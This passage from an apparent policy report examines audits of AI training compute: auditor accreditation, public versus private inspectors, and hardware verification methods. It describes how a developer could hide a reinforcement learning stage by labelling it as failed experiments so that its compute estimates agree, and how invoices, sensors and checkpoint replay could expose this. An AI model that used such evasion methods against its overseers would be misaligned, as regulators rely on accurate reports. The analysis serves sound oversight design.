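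The audit firm could also leave the most sensitive records with the developer and keep only a digital fingerprint of each file. An inspector could ask for the original years later and confirm it was unchanged, because any change to the file would change its fingerprint. The developer would need a legal duty to keep the originals, since a fingerprint is useless without them.

Finding a suitable assessor may be harder than vetting one. Articles 58 to 60 of the AVR require an accreditation body to assemble an assessment team that understands the activity group, and allow it to add technical experts. For compute audits, these people would come from the same small pool as the auditors, and they couldn't impartially assess a firm they had recently worked for. Accreditation bodies were expected to need several months of training in 2026 even for CBAM, which is much closer to their existing work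 than compute audits are, according to environnement.public.lu.

Not every country would need its own specialists, however. According to GreenSutra, Cyprus, Estonia, Ireland and Malta don't offer CBAM accreditation, and the CBAM rules let firms from such countries apply elsewhere. With only a few compute audit firms, one accreditation body could serve the whole EU. It might need just two or three assessors with the right background, so that one could step aside over a conflict of interest. But accreditation bodies normally evaluate one another, and a single specialist body would have no peers who understood its work.

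### What a competent auditor can still miss

Confusing two peak rates is an honest mistake, but a developer that wants to report less than 10^25 operations can deliberately make its figures agree. Suppose it uses 9 × 10^24 operations on pre-training and 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, then labels the second stage as failed experiments for another model. The parameter and hardware formulas will both give 9 × 10^24, because the developer has left the same work out of both. The energy figure will also match if it covers only the declared jobs.

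Erben and colleagues see a weakness in comparing estimates, which is that it doesn't check the inputs directly. To do that, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold gap between estimates as evidence of non-compliance. But a developer with a true compute total of 5 × 10^25 could report 9 × 10^24, which is too low by a factor of less than six, and its two estimates might still agree perfectly.

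A competent auditor can make such a lie harder to maintain. An auditor who gets the cloud provider's invoice will see more hours than the declared jobs account for. One who understands reinforcement learning may also notice that the released model was built from a checkpoint produced by a "failed experiment". To hide this, the developer would have to falsify more records and involve more employees, any of whom might reveal it.

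But the auditor can do this only if they have the right to see jobs outside the declared run and have invoices from every provider the developer used. An accreditation scheme will work best for developers that are trying to report honestly. For the others, protected channels for whistleblowers and access to records of the whole cluster would probably achieve more than another year of auditor training.

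### Would public inspectors do better?

Public inspectors would avoid some of these difficulties, since they have no clients to lose and can get security clearances. Stein and colleagues compared nine audit regimes, mostly in the United States, in fields such as aviation, medical software and company accounts. They found that public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the possible harm was large or uncertain, claims were costly to verify, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market.

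The study recommends that public bodies carry out the most sensitive evaluations of AI models themselves. Private firms could do most governance and security audits under public oversight. The study mentions compute audits as an emerging type but doesn't place them in either category.

The case for public inspectors of compute is mixed. The sensitivity of training records and the concentration of the market in six developers support it. The arguments against it are that recalculating a total is easier to standardise than testing for dangerous capabilities, and that a wrong total causes no direct harm. The study describes who audits each industry but doesn't measure which arrangement works best.

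Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of people for AI audits. They scaled the staffing of existing US regimes to a domestic AI industry worth $25 billion.

| Regime | Actual audit staff | Scaled to the AI industry | Share of technical specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
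| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% |

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are very rough. The highest estimate comes from multiplying a staff of 40 by more than 30, and the AI industry has long outgrown its 2024 size.

Checking compute alone would take far fewer people. The two-site audit described earlier involved six people. If each spent six weeks on it, 15 such audits a year would take 540 weeks of work, or about 12 full-time staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, so adding 12 would expand it by about a third, which is not unrealistic.

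Government inspectors would need the same skills as private auditors. Some would have to trace reinforcement learning logs, and someone outside the team would have to recompute the total. Working for the government doesn't guarantee either. The FDA trains its own drug inspectors, yet they differed widely in how often they found serious problems. An agency would still need to write criteria, observe inspectors on the job and have an outside body check its work. It would also have to recruit performance engineers on public salaries.

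Stein and colleagues mention a middle option, in which firms are appointed to audits from a pool of private auditors according to their expertise. This looks like the better option for compute. If the regulator appointed the firms, a firm couldn't lose its next job by upsetting a developer. The regulator could also share out the audits of custom chips so that every firm stayed in practice. The firms would still need accreditation, because the regulator has to know which jobs each one can handle.

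### Could technology replace the auditor?

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check how organisations use large clusters of AI chips. They have international agreements in mind, where a government might help hide a violation. The last column of the table is an inference from how each method works.

| Method | How it would work | Skills still required |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Chip design and hardware security |
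| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Networking and distributed training |
| Sensors outside the chips | Sensors measure power, for example, while a secure cluster repeats part of the training | Metering and performance engineering |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through protected channels | Investigation, with help from someone who understands training |
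| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Interviewing, with the same technical help |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for undeclared training and data centers | Intelligence analysis |

Repeating part of the training is the check most like an ordinary audit test. The checker starts from one of the developer's checkpoints, trains on the declared data and sees whether the result matches the next checkpoint. A run of 940,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps has 940 intervals. If the developer had falsified 10% of them, a random sample of 30 would include at least one false interval about 96% of the time. Repeating those 30 intervals would take roughly 3% of the original compute.

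But a hidden reinforcement learning stage wouldn't be among the 940 intervals. To find it, the checker would also need sensors that show how much work the whole data center did.

Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip features and external devices until research makes substantial progress. The strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware, and some existing chips might need replacing. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but their success depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

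An auditor would still have work to do once the devices were finished. The nitric acid plant had a continuous analyser, but the team still needed an expert to interpret its readings. Someone would likewise have to calibrate the sensors in a data center and investigate strange readings. Sensor data also wouldn't show whether a discarded branch or a batch of synthetic data belongs in the legal total. Deciding that takes a person who knows the counting rules and can trace the released model back through its checkpoints.
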